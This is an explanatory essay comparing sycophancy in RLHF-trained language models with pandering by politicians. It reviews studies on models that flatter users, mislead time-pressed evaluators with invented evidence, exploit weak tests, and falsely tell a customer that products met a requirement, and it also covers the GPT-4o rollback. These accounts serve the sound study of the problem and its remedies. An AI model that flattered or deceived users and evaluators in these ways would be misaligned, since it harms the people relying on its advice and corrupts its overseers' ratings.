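Suppose $p$ is 40%, and the advantage and optimisation strength are both 1. Training then raises agreement to 64%. If the starting model agrees only 2% of the time, the same training raises agreement to just 5%. Good factual training before RLHF therefore offers some protection, because agreement rises by fewer percentage points when the starting model rarely agrees. But this protection is limited, since an optimisation strength of 5 would raise agreement from 2% to 75%.

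The average score of each kind of answer can also mislead. Suppose a model starts out agreeing 40% of the time. Every correction scores 1, while nine in ten agreeing answers score 0 and the tenth, which is unusually persuasive, scores 4. Agreeing answers then average only 0.4. Training with a strength of 0.1 reduces agreement slightly, to 39%, but training with a strength of 1 raises it to 61% because it makes the persuasive answers far more common. A developer who saw agreement fall after a short run could wrongly expect it to keep falling with more training.

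#### Where the advantage comes from

Shapira and colleagues trace the advantage of agreeing answers to the raters. For each pair of an agreeing answer and a correcting one, they take the logarithm of the odds that a rater prefers the agreeing answer, then average over the pairs. If the reward model can reproduce raters' preferences exactly, agreeing answers score higher on average whenever the result is positive. If it can't, the raters' bias has to be large enough to outweigh the reward model's errors.

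Whether the reward favours agreement depends on the size of the majorities as well as how often agreement wins. Suppose 60% of raters prefer the agreeing answer in each of nine pairs, but only 1% prefer it in a tenth, where the mistake is glaring. The average log-odds of preferring agreement are about −0.09, so the reward slightly favours correction even though agreement won nine of the ten comparisons.

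Collecting equal numbers of conversations from both sides of a dispute does not help either. The bias is towards whatever the user already thinks, so raters can reward agreement with users on either side, and a reward model fitted to those choices will favour agreement with both.

Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters might prefer answers that agree with a user's mistaken belief. Raters may find agreement kinder, even when they don't share the belief. Or they may share it, and so think the agreeing answer is correct. Based on the second explanation, Shapira and colleagues conjecture that training will produce more sycophancy when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. They haven't tested this, but it would apply to thumbs-up buttons, which let users rate answers to their own prompts.

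To see how common the advantage is, they took factual questions on which the user had stated a wrong answer or disputed the model's first one. For each question, they had a model write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers, then scored them with publicly available reward models. Correcting answers scored higher on average on most questions, but agreeing answers did on roughly 30% to 40%.

The advantage also predicted the effect of optimisation. When Shapira and colleagues sampled several answers and kept the highest-scoring one, sampling more answers increased sycophancy on the questions where agreement had the advantage and reduced it on the rest. This supports their explanation of the mixed results in earlier work. The theory assumes unlimited data and perfect optimisation, so it predicts the direction of change in a real model better than the amount.

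#### A penalty for agreement

If agreeing answers score too highly, developers could subtract something from their scores. Shapira and colleagues work out the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement with false beliefs:

$$\lambda = \max\left(0,\ \frac{1}{s}\ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right)$$

Here $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the average values of $e^{sr}$ for agreeing and correcting answers. In the simple example, the penalty is exactly 1, the size of the advantage, and agreement stays at 40%. In the example with the rare persuasive answer, the penalty is 0.85 at a strength of 1. The weak training required no penalty because agreement was already falling. This penalty changes the trained model less than any other way of preventing an increase in agreement.

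A model held to 40% agreement still endorses two false claims in five. The penalty also requires a way to detect agreement, which is hard when users only imply their views, and the model may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. The penalty must apply only when the user is wrong, or it would discourage agreement with people who are right. Shapira and colleagues tested the mechanism but not their correction. They cite Papadatos and Freedman, who reduced sycophancy in 2024 by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward.

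### The GPT-4o update

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the standing instructions that accompany every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

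In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, the company first blamed its focus on short-term feedback. On 2 May, it explained that the update had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including the new signal from users' ratings. Together, it said, these changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

Giving users' ratings more weight can make training favor agreeing with users over correcting them, even if the ratings themselves stay the same. Suppose the main signal scores a correction 1 point above an agreeing answer, while users' ratings put the agreeing answer 2 points ahead. If the main signal has 80% of the weight and users' ratings have the rest, the correction scores 0.4 points higher overall. If the main signal has 60%, the agreeing answer scores 0.2 points higher.

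Users' ratings come from the people who wrote the prompts, so the episode fits Shapira and colleagues' conjecture. The episode doesn't confirm the conjecture, because OpenAI changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment.

Before the release, some expert testers warned OpenAI that the model felt slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy. Standard tests of the model's behaviour looked good, and users in a trial seemed to like it. OpenAI released the update because those users had responded well.

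This decision resembles an official's choice more than the model's behaviour does. OpenAI had favourable ratings and vague doubts from its testers, and it followed the ratings. That falls short of pandering, since nobody at the company appears to have concluded that the update would harm users. In the formal models, too, an official whose private signal is weak enough does best to follow public opinion. By its own account, OpenAI's mistake was to give the ratings too much weight relative to the testers' doubts.

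It has since promised to test models for sycophancy before release, and to block releases over problems with a model's behaviour even when users' ratings are good. It also said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, which is closer to asking people to rate advice after they know how it turned out.

### Approval and users' judgement

OpenAI's account shows that users liked the update at first, but not whether it harmed them. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments on personal advice that measured both approval and harm.

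The researchers first tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had decided that the writer was in the wrong in every post chosen, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases on average. The models also endorsed 47% of statements describing harmful conduct, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

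These figures compare the models' verdicts with people's, not with the models' own neutral verdicts, so a model that sides with the writer may be pandering or may just be lenient. One test would be to have the other person in the conflict describe the same events and see whether the model sides with them instead.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the most realistic one, 800 people recalled a conflict of their own and discussed it with a model over eight turns. For one group, the model endorsed what they had done about as often as leading commercial models do, while for the other it disapproved. The first group rated themselves about 1 point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale than the second group did, and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The conflicts were deliberately ambiguous and fairly minor,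 so the results may not apply to more serious ones, according to a preprint of the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025).

The other two experiments used imagined conflicts and found larger effects. When people wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had read a disapproving answer apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an approving one. Telling people whether the answer came from a human or an AI did not change its influence, although they trusted it less when they thought it came from an AI.

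Even so, people rated the endorsing answers 9% to 15% higher in quality. They also trusted the endorsing model more and were more willing to use it again. Some called it "objective" or "fair" when it had only repeated their view. They were rewarding the answers that served them worse, and pandering in elections depends on voters doing the same with candidates.

Every model in the experiments either endorsed or disapproved, because Cheng and colleagues found that people often took neutral answers as support. The results therefore don't show how much of the difference came from endorsement making people more self-righteous and how much from disapproval making them less so. The experiments also measured only what people intended to do right after the conversation, when they had no way of knowing whether an apology would have helped.

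Some of those who felt "in the right" may also have been right. In the imagined conflicts, the forum's verdict gives some reason to think they weren't, but for people's own conflicts there was only one side of the story. A model asked about such a conflict also has only one side, but it could still ask how the other person saw things. The endorsing answers were less likely to mention the other person at all.

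### Crafted talk and convincing wrong answers

Training on approval might also produce something like crafted talk. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked whether such training could make wrong answers more convincing without improving accuracy.

Wen and colleagues had people judge models' output in two tasks, before and after RLHF, and compared their verdicts with known correct answers. In one task, a model answered a question about a passage of several thousand words and argued for its answer. Evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide whether the answer was right. In the other task, a model wrote a program, and students experienced in the programming language had ten minutes to check it.

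Training raised approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely improved accuracy. On the reading task, evaluators accepted 41% of wrong answers before training and 65% after when the reward model was built for that task. With a reward model fitted to general preferences, the share they accepted rose from 47% to 70%. The trained models supported wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. Their programs were harder to read and contained fewer of the errors that people usually look for.

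The models' behavior only partly resembles crafted talk. Clinton's advisers had a health plan and looked for words to sell it, whereas the models had no position to defend before training and nobody told them to persuade anyone. Training made convincing arguments more common, whether or not the answers they supported were right. The behavior isn't quite pandering either, since the evaluators had no prior opinion for the models to match.

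Later work casts doubt on how far the experiment's results apply to ordinary RLHF. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reviewed the code and reported major bugs that made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. They fixed the problems in one experiment, reran it and found no evidence for the original claims. They don't dispute that optimising for human approval can reward models for misleading people.

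The programming task shows how much a model's behavior depends on the training reward. Wen and colleagues rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests, to imitate evaluators who wrote only two or three simple tests. A program could therefore earn the full reward by handling only the easy cases. The evaluators did accept more wrong answers from the trained models, which shows that people under time pressure can be misled in this way. It is still uncertain how often ordinary training produces such answers.

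## What changes when evaluators see the results

OpenAI's promise to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction fits the election models, in which officials gain less from pandering when voters are likely to learn a policy's results before they vote. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tried the equivalent on AI models by having evaluators rate advice after learning how it turned out.

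### Rating advice after the outcome

In ordinary RLHF, raters judge an answer before anyone acts on it, so their ratings partly reflect a guess about what will happen next. The answer can influence that guess. For example, a customer may rate a shop's chatbot highly because it made him too optimistic about a television, and his later disappointment doesn't change the rating.

Liang and colleagues propose reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), which adds two steps before the rating. A simulated customer decides what to buy, and a language model then simulates the outcome. The evaluator rates the conversation knowing both the decision and the outcome. The simulator can work without seeing what the chatbot told the customer, so although the simulated outcome may be wrong, the chatbot can't make it more favourable through exaggeration or flattery.

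The main test was set in an imaginary shop. In each conversation, the chatbot had a list of facts about three items, such as the resolution of three televisions, and the customer had to ask for those facts. The customer had one requirement and sometimes also wanted the lowest price. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying an item that failed the requirement scored −1. Buying a suitable item scored the price of the cheapest suitable item divided by the price paid. If two suitable televisions cost $1,438 and $1,860, buying the first scored 1 and buying the second scored 0.77.

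Pandering is easier to identify here than in most tests because Liang and colleagues gave the chatbot its information in its instructions. In one conversation, the customer needed 8K resolution and none of the three televisions had it. The chatbot trained on immediate ratings told him that two did, while the one trained with hindsight told him that none did.

When Llama-2-7B, a small model, was trained on immediate ratings from simulated customers, it received mostly fives out of five, but the customers' average score fell to −0.71. Training with hindsight raised the average score to 0.18. The score still reached 0.12 when Llama-2-7B did the simulating itself, instead of a model ten times its size.

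Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people and split them evenly between two chatbots, one trained each way. Participants asked about the items, decided whether to buy one and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether their item met the requirement, and everyone rated the service again. Finally, buyers chose whether to keep or return the item, and the researchers used this choice to measure regret.

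| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (the score above) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |

A developer who collected only the immediate ratings would have had no reason to prefer either chatbot. For the chatbot trained with hindsight, but not the one trained on immediate ratings, those ratings correlated significantly with how well the purchase served the customer. Training with hindsight therefore made even the immediate ratings more informative.

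These results agree with the election models' prediction, but the test was easy. Both chatbots were small, with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The outcome was a single fact that buyers learned at once and with certainty, which is rarely true of advice about careers or health. A larger AI model gave all the ratings used in training. Liang and colleagues compared its choices with those of 30 people in ten scenarios, and it always preferred the same shop as the majority. But ten shopping scenarios are little evidence of how well it would stand in for people on other subjects.

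The benefit also carried over only weakly to sycophancy in general. On a separate benchmark, the score for how much answers shift with users' preferences was 0.685 for the original model, 0.700 after training on immediate ratings and 0.667 after training with hindsight.

Another weakness is that buyers learned only about the item they had bought. In one conversation, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $770 and $950. The chatbot trained with hindsight told him that the $950 one was the only suitable choice, and he bought it. The racks did adjust, so he saw no sign that he could have saved $180. Liang and colleagues also tried showing evaluators the facts about all three items, but outside a simulated shop nobody has such a list. Voters have the same problem, because they see the results of the tax cut that passed but not those of the budget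 that could have passed instead.

### How agreement passes for quality

Even a fair-minded evaluator may end up rewarding agreement if she never sees the results. *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) shows how this happens between a worker and a supervisor. Suppose a supervisor wants to know the best thickness for a machine part. She has a rough estimate and pays an employee to make a better one. She wants him to work hard, but she can't watch him work. As Overcoming Bias' *Why Yes Men* explains, if nobody will ever learn more than these two estimates, she can only reward him for coming close to hers.

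This makes sense even if the supervisor isn't vain, because careful work is usually closer to the truth than careless work, and so closer to any reasonable estimate of it, including hers. But if the employee has some idea of what she thinks, he can earn more by slanting his report towards her view. Prendergast found that firms may do better to give up incentive pay, which removes his reason to slant the report but also his reason to work hard. Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, replied that a well-designed contract could secure both effort and honesty.

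A rater who can't verify an answer is in much the same position as the supervisor. She can compare the answer with what she already thinks, and answers that match are usually better. This becomes a problem when training makes the model good at predicting what she thinks.

Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro found a similar effect in a 2006 model of the news media. According to Chicago Booth's *Spin Cycle*, a media firm that wants a reputation for accuracy will be reluctant to report evidence that conflicts with its audience's beliefs, even if it thinks the evidence is true.

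Suppose readers are 80% sure that a distant war is going well. A good newspaper always finds out the truth, and a poor one is right 70% of the time. If both report what they find, the good paper will report success 80% of the time and the poor one 62%. A reader who gave a paper a 50% chance of being good should raise that to 56% if it reports success, and lower it to 34% if it reports failure. The reader is reasoning correctly, but a paper that cares about its reputation has a reason to suppress bad news.

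This changes if the reader later learns that the war was going badly. A newspaper that reported failure then has a 59% chance of being good, and one that reported success must be poor. Gentzkow and Shapiro therefore predicted more bias on subjects whose outcomes emerge slowly, such as foreign wars, and less on those with immediate outcomes, such as weather forecasts and sports scores. Marginal Revolution's *Jesse Shapiro on media bias* (2006) notes that almost nobody accuses the *New York Times* or Fox News of slanting the weather.

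The same reasoning could explain why people in Cheng and Lee's experiments called a model "objective" when it had only repeated their view. They may have enjoyed the flattery, but someone fairly confident in her own view also has some reason to think better of a source that shares it.

### Seeing a decision without its result

Giving an evaluator more information about an adviser can make the advice worse if the information is of the wrong kind. *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (Prat, 2005) distinguishes between observing what someone decided and observing how the decision turned out.

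His simplest example can be retold with a fund manager who must choose between shares and bonds each year. Shares do better in half of all years. Half of managers are good and half are bad, and the managers don't know which they are. Good managers always recognise a year when shares will do better, but in other years their judgement is no better than a coin toss. Bad managers' judgement is no better than a coin toss in any year.

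Suppose investors see both what the manager bought and how it performed. If managers followed their judgement, the investors' estimates of the chance that a manager is good would be:

| Manager bought | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Shares | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Bonds | 1/2 | 0 |

In a good year for shares, the manager gets 2/3 for buying shares and 0 for buying bonds. In a good year for bonds, she gets 1/2 either way. She therefore buys shares whatever she thinks, and when every manager does this, they are right only half the time. If investors see only whether she was right, she can impress them only by being right, so she follows her judgement and succeeds five times in eight.

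Prat points to suggestive evidence from real funds. A 1992 study by Josef Lakonishok and colleagues found that American pension funds performed worse than mutual funds, even though professionals monitored the pension funds closely and required managers to explain their strategies. Mutual fund investors mostly looked at yearly returns. The two kinds of fund may differ in other ways, so this is weak support.

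Voters can't usually judge a policy without knowing what it was, and hiding it would prevent representatives from giving the explanations Pitkin thought they owed. Prat's more practical result is that information about decisions and information about results work best together. The more likely evaluators are to see results, the more safely they can be shown decisions, because fear of failure then deters decision-makers from choosing whatever looks clever. The problem arises when a decision is visible but its result is distant, as in Prat's example of a health system reform, whose provisions the public can read at once but whose effects take years to develop.

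With most advice from AI models, the user also reads the answer long before finding out whether it was right. But developers have more freedom to choose how a model is judged than governments have to choose how voters judge them. Developers already reward models for writing code that passes tests, and they could similarly score a shopping chatbot only on whether the customer got a suitable television, not on the conversation.

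### When voters choose what to check

Even when results are available, finding out about them takes time. Devdariani and Hirsch added this to Canes-Wrone, Herron and Shotts's model. After seeing the incumbent's policy, the voter can spend time learning whether it was right, and she does so only if the answer might change her vote. If she already intends to re-elect the incumbent, only learning that the policy failed would change her vote, and an unpopular policy is more likely to have failed.

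In the tax cut example, with the same numbers as before, the cut has a 60% chance of being right, and a less able official's forecasts are correct 70% of the time. The incumbent has a 50% chance of being highly able, and the challenger has a 40% chance. If officials follow their forecasts, a vote for the cut is wrong 11% of the time and a vote against it 21% of the time. On a scale where one right decision is worth 1, checking the result is worth about 0.011 to the voter after a vote for the cut and 0.023 after a vote against it.

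If checking costs the voter less than 0.011, she checks whichever way the legislator votes. The legislator can then keep her seat only by being right, so she follows her forecasts. If checking costs more than 0.023, the voter never checks. The legislator is comfortably ahead, so she again follows her forecasts. Between these costs, the voter is more likely to check a vote against the cut, which gives a less able legislator a reason to avoid voting that way.

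When the cost of checking is 0.015, for example, a less able legislator votes for the cut about 18% of the time when her forecasts are against it. Checking helps the voter choose between the candidates, which raises her payoff by about 0.002 after subtracting the cost of checking. But the legislator's pandering lowers the voter's payoff by about 0.009, so the voter would be better off if she couldn't check. The loss is small, but it means that slightly reducing the cost of information can hurt the people who use it.

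This harm depends on the legislator being badly informed. In the example, it disappears once less able officials' forecasts are correct more than about 71% of the time, because ignoring them then does more damage than the scrutiny does. Devdariani and Hirsch find that in a close race, checking only one policy can even make such officials honest. An official who expects to lose her seat over an unpopular vote may cast it anyway if she thinks the voter will investigate and find she was right.

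When the incumbent is behind, the voter is looking for a success that would change her mind, and the popular policy is more likely to succeed. The incumbent may then pander to attract her attention. Fake leadership requires an incumbent who is behind to expect more scrutiny of the unpopular policy, so voters who choose what to check never cause it. The extra scrutiny would have to come from another source, such as a press that investigates only controversial decisions.

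Results can also depend partly on luck. In late 2014, Georgia's currency fell sharply against the dollar, and many Georgians who had borrowed in dollars struggled to repay. They turned against the government, although an independent central bank was responsible for the currency. *Agency Problems in Political Science* (Devdariani, 2022) models voters who know how well off they are but can't separate the effect of a policy from that of such a shock, which the incumbent can foresee.

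An incumbent has no reason to pander when a shock is big enough to decide the election whatever she does, or too small to hide whether her policy worked. A moderate shock can give her a reason if she is poorly informed. If she expects moderately bad luck, choosing the popular policy may be her only hope of re-election, and if she expects moderately good luck, it protects her in case the policy fails.

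### When users check only what surprises them

Users may check an AI model's answer only when it surprises them. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Cheng and Reshidi, 2026) shows that this habit can give an AI company a reason to make its model sycophantic, even if users don't reward agreement.

In their set-up, a company advertises how reliable its model is, perhaps by citing its results in mathematics. A user asking about her house doesn't know whether the model is as reliable on that subject. She judges this from its answer and, if she checks the answer, from what she learns. The company wants her to believe that the model is as good as advertised. In training, the company decides how the model will turn its estimates into answers, and the user knows what it has decided. An answer is sycophantic if it is closer than the model's best estimate to what she already thought,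 and exaggerated if it is further away.

Suppose she expects an extension to add $10,000 to the value of her house, and the model's evidence alone points to $20,000. An honest estimate combines the two, giving the evidence more weight the more reliable it is. Let that weight be 0.97 if the model is as reliable as advertised and 0.3 if it isn't. The honest answer is then $19,700 from the reliable model and $13,000 from the less reliable one.

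#### Checking at a constant rate

A more reliable model's answers differ more from what the user expected, so a bold answer is a sign of reliability. The company therefore has the less reliable model exaggerate. If users never check, the best policy multiplies each departure from their expectations by $\sqrt{0.97/0.3}$, or about 1.8, which turns the $13,000 answer into $15,400. This makes the model's answers as varied as a reliable model's.

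Checking limits the exaggeration, because an exaggerated answer tends to be further from the truth. If users check a quarter of all answers regardless of content, the multiplier falls to 1.19 and the answer to about $13,600. If they check every answer, the multiplier is 1.06 and the answer is about $13,200. The multiplier never reaches 1, because a very slight exaggeration makes the model look more reliable and is almost impossible to detect.

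Gentzkow and Shapiro found the opposite because they studied a different kind of answer. Their newspaper can report only success or failure, and a good newspaper reports the expected outcome more often. Cheng and Reshidi's model gives a number, and a good model's numbers are more spread out. Elections show the same contrast: candidates pander on yes-or-no votes and exaggerate when they can propose any amount of spending on flood defences.

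#### Checking surprising answers more often

A check hurts the less reliable model on average even if it answers honestly, because its honest answers are less accurate. Write $\beta_H$ for the advertised weight and $\beta_L$ for the true one. Each check of an honest answer lowers the logarithm of the odds that the user gives to the model being as good as advertised by an average of

$$D_0 = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{1-\beta_L}{1-\beta_H} - 1 - \ln\frac{1-\beta_L}{1-\beta_H}\right]$$

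With a true weight of 0.3, this is about 0.1 if the company advertises 0.6 and about 9.6 if it advertises 0.97, so a company that promises near-perfect answers has much more to lose from a check.

If users check every answer equally often, the company can't avoid this cost by changing the answers. But if they check surprising answers more, it can avoid some checks by moving answers towards what users expect. When the difference in checking is large enough, the benefit of fewer checks outweighs the advantage of looking bold. In Cheng and Reshidi's worked example, users almost never check an answer that matches their expectations, and they check up to a quarter of surprising ones. The company's best policy is then to move about 85% of the model's estimates towards the user's view. It exaggerates only the most surprising ones, which users would check about as often without the exaggeration.

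Advertising greater reliability makes sycophancy more widespread. Sycophancy fades if the model is nearly as good as advertised, because checking its answers reveals little. It also fades if the model knows almost nothing about the subject. Its honest estimates would then all be close to what users expected, which would reveal how little it knows, so the company spreads them out instead.

Cheng and Reshidi's theory could help explain why sycophancy varies by topic. They cite Çelebi and colleagues, who found that models adopted the wrong answers of self-described experts more often in international law than in elementary mathematics. But raters also know less about international law, so training on their approval could produce the same pattern.

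There is no evidence yet that any company chooses its model's answers this way, and few users know how a company has trained its model. Still, training on users' ratings might lead to similar behaviour without anyone intending it. If users check only the answers that surprise them and mark down the mistakes they find, wrong answers that match their beliefs will keep their good ratings.

Cheng and Reshidi also conclude that no pattern of checking makes complete honesty the company's best policy, but in Devdariani and Hirsch's model, easy checking makes officials honest. Those officials want to make the right decision as well as win, while Cheng and Reshidi's company cares only about how reliable its model looks.

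### What to check, and when

Both models support checking agreeable answers as often as surprising ones. Suppose a developer can pay experts to verify 100 of 10,000 conversations. Choosing them at random would give both kinds of answer the same chance of being checked, whereas choosing those that users complained about would miss most of the flattery, because people seldom complain about answers they like. Random checks may leave some exaggeration, but in the house example it was only 6% when users checked everything.

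The dishwasher conversation shows that a check should also cover what an answer leaves out. An expert who checked only whether the $950 machine had adjustable racks would have approved the answer. To find the omission, she would have had to compare the answer with all the information the chatbot had.

Liang and colleagues also show how to work out how long to wait before asking for a rating. Let $\gamma$ be how much a person values something one month from now relative to today. If the evaluator sees the results up to month $N$, the error in comparing two pieces of advice is at most a share $\gamma^{N+1}$ of everything that could be at stake. With $\gamma$ at 0.9, that share is 90% for an immediate rating, 48% after six months, 25% after a year and 7% after two years. These are worst cases, and the value of some advice, such as what to have for dinner, becomes clear much sooner.

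A rating from the man with the café would be far more useful after a year than on the afternoon he got the advice. By then, though, the developer may have replaced the model that advised him. His café may also have failed because of roadworks nobody could have predicted, so it would help to ask him both whether the advice was sound at the time and whether he was happy with the outcome.

Simulation avoids the delay but requires a simulator that can accurately predict how cafés perform. If it makes the same error as the model about how quickly cafés break even, the simulated outcomes will be wrong in the same way. The owner's excitement should at least not affect them, provided that the simulator's input leaves out how he described his plan. In that respect, simulating an outcome is much like asking the model a neutral question.

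Questions differ in how soon they can have a useful answer:

- **At once or within days.** A program runs or fails, a television has the feature or lacks it, and tomorrow's weather arrives. Developers can reward these results directly.
- **After months or years.** Businesses, medical treatments and health reforms belong here. Late ratings and simulations can help, but each is incomplete.
- **Never.** Nobody sees the flood that a levee prevented, or how a prisoner would have behaved if the judge had released him a year earlier. Moral questions may have no outcome that would settle them.

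Many everyday requests for advice fall into the last group. Someone who asks a model whether to apologise to a friend will learn what follows from her choice, but not what would have happened had she chosen differently. If the model tells her she was right and she never apologises, she may lose the friend and still rate the advice highly a year later.

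## Majorities, minorities and decisions kept away from approval

Evaluators who see the results of a decision can better judge what it did for them. This doesn't protect a minority, because most evaluators may like a decision that harms the minority even after seeing its results.

Suppose a town is deciding whether to send lorries down one residential street to keep them out of the centre. Most residents would gain a little, but the households on the street would lose, either slightly or badly, depending on how many lorries come at night.

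### When officials shouldn't need approval

Maskin and Tirole extended their model to conflicts of this kind. The majority knows it wants the diversion and the street's residents know they don't, but voters don't know which choice is better for the town as a whole. With probability $x$, the harm to the street is small and the town gains $B$ overall from the diversion. Otherwise the harm is large and the town loses $L$ overall. Leaving the lorries where they are has a value of zero.

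Officials know how large the harm would be. Some always side with the majority, some always side with the minority, and others weigh both and choose what is best overall. Suppose these make up 30%, 30% and 40% of officials, and that $B$ is 1 and $L$ is 2. Expected welfare over two such decisions is then:

| Who decides | $x=0.9$ | $x=0.8$ | $x=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voters, directly | 1.40 | 0.80 | −1.00 |
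| An official they can't remove | 1.14 | 0.88 | 0.10 |
| An elected official who panders | 1.27 | 0.84 | −0.45 |
| An elected official who follows her own preference | 1.30 | 0.98 | 0.03 |

Voters who decide directly always choose the diversion. Direct voting works best when the diversion will almost certainly do little harm, and very badly when serious harm is as likely as not. An elected official who is desperate to keep her seat approves the diversion too, even if she knows the street will suffer and she would otherwise have protected it.

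If she cares less about her seat, she follows her own preference, and voters keep her only if she chose the diversion. When $x$ is 0.8, this helps the town, mainly because voters remove officials who always side with the street. When $x$ is 0.5, it hurts the town, because voters keep the officials who always side with the majority and half the time remove an official who weighed both sides fairly.

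Nobody can measure $x$ for every decision, but Maskin and Tirole think the US Constitution provides a rough substitute. If a decision affects a constitutional guarantee, a minority probably has a lot to lose, and the decision goes to federal judges, who hold office for life. Other decisions stay with elected officials.

Maskin and Tirole also favour an official whom voters can't remove when voters know little about the question, when answering it takes expertise that is hard to acquire, or when the results appear slowly. Technical decisions often meet all three conditions. Maskin and Tirole would still leave the most important decisions to elected officials or to voters themselves, because officials are less likely to pander on these, so voters can learn something about officials' aims from their choices.

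They also argue that officials whom voters can't remove should have less discretion. In the earlier example, an official has a 0.7 chance of sharing voters' aims, and the popular action has a 0.6 chance of being right. Suppose a right decision is worth 1 and the status quo has a known value between 0 and 1. An official whom voters can't remove should be free to depart from the status quo only if the status quo is worth less than 0.7. For an elected official who doesn't pander, the limit is 0.72. The elected official gets more freedom because voters can learn from her decisions and replace her. The US Supreme Court, for example, can rule only on cases that people bring to it and is supposed to follow existing law, while Congress sets its own agenda.

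### Pooling raters who disagree

Standard RLHF pools ratings from people with different needs, without regard to who gave which rating. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that when raters disagree, a reward model trained this way ranks answers by *Borda count*, a voting rule that scores each answer by the average probability that a rater prefers it to another answer. The result holds for unlimited data and a reward model free to give each answer any score.

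Their example is a company that trains a college admissions chatbot on its customers' ratings. Most customers are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of US aid for low-income students. To put numbers on this, suppose 80% of the raters are well off, and that the chatbot has three possible answers to a general question about applying. The values below run from 0 to 10:

| Answer | Value to well-off students | Value to low-income students | Average value | Comparisons won |
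|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay tips | 6 | 2 | 5.2 | 90% |
| Campus visits | 5.5 | 1 | 4.6 | 40% |
| Pell Grants | 5 | 10 | 6.0 | 20% |

The answer about grants has the highest average value but wins the fewest comparisons. A reward model fitted to these ratings would score the three answers at about 2.6, 0.7 and 0. If the starting model gave each answer a third of the time, training with $\beta = 1$ would reduce the share about grants to about 6%.

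Comparisons record which answer a rater prefers but not by how much. If low-income students valued the answer about grants at 2.1 instead of 10, their comparisons would be the same, but essay tips would have the highest average value. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always rank answers by average value from such comparisons, however many it has. They also point out that ignoring the strength of preferences has an advantage, because catering to a small group with extreme views could be dangerous.

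Borda count can pick a different winner from majority rule. Suppose the company replaces the answer about campus visits with one that combines essay tips with a paragraph on grants. Well-off students like essay tips best, then the combined answer, then grants alone. Low-income students like the combined answer best, then grants alone, then essay tips. If 60% of raters are well off, essay tips win 60% of their comparisons and the combined answer wins 70%, so the combined answer gets the top score even though most raters prefer essay tips. Once more than two-thirds of raters are well off, essay tips win, so the company influences the outcome when it decides whom to recruit.

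*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes Borda count as favouring broadly acceptable answers over divisive ones. The usual criticism is that it favours bland answers. Its results also depend on details that have little to do with anyone's preferences. For example, many developers reduce several people's ratings of a pair to the majority's choice before they fit the reward model. If 60% of raters were well off, essay tips would then win every comparison. Near-duplicate answers also affect the results. If the company happened to sample four paraphrases of the essay tips, each would win 54% of its comparisons and the combined answer only 52%.

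Raters can also gain by misreporting what they think. If just over a third of the well-off raters falsely rated the combined answer as worse than grants alone, essay tips would rank first. A paid rater has little reason to do this, but an organised group of users might.

Real reward models depart from the Borda result in other ways. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a model can rank an answer below one that every rater likes less, because it must score all answers with a single set of parameters. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a more favourable result, that RLHF respects the majority preference between two answers if a single evaluator labels each comparison.

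### Who loses, and how much

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) calculated how much average value such training can lose in the worst case. A method's *distortion* is the best average value any model could give users, divided by the average value the method delivers. A distortion of 2 means that users may get half the value they could have had.

In their model, each rater chooses between two answers by the Bradley-Terry formula, using the rater's own values for the answers, between 0 and 1, instead of a reward model's scores. The formula multiplies the difference between the values by $k$, which measures how closely choices follow values. Suppose $k$ is 5, a fifth of raters value answer A at 1 and answer B at 0, and the rest value B at 0.1 and A at 0. The minority picks A 99% of the time, and the majority picks B 62% of the time. Overall, A wins half the comparisons,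 so the ratings show a tie, even though A's average value is 0.20 and B's is 0.08. The minority's stronger preference barely shows in the ratings because the minority is almost certain to pick A.

If each rater makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{k}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-k}}{1-e^{-k}}$$

when there are many possible answers. With $k$ at 5, this is about 2.5. Nash learning from human feedback achieves this guarantee by training a model whose answers should win at least half of their comparisons against any rival model's. When $k$ is large, RLHF's worst case is at least about twice as bad, and with a limit on how far the model can move from its starting point, it can grow exponentially with $k$. These are worst cases, and Gölz and colleagues don't estimate how much users lose in practice. Halpern and colleagues report that asking each rater for two comparisons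 instead of one can, under some conditions, reveal what kinds of rater there are and how strong their preferences are.

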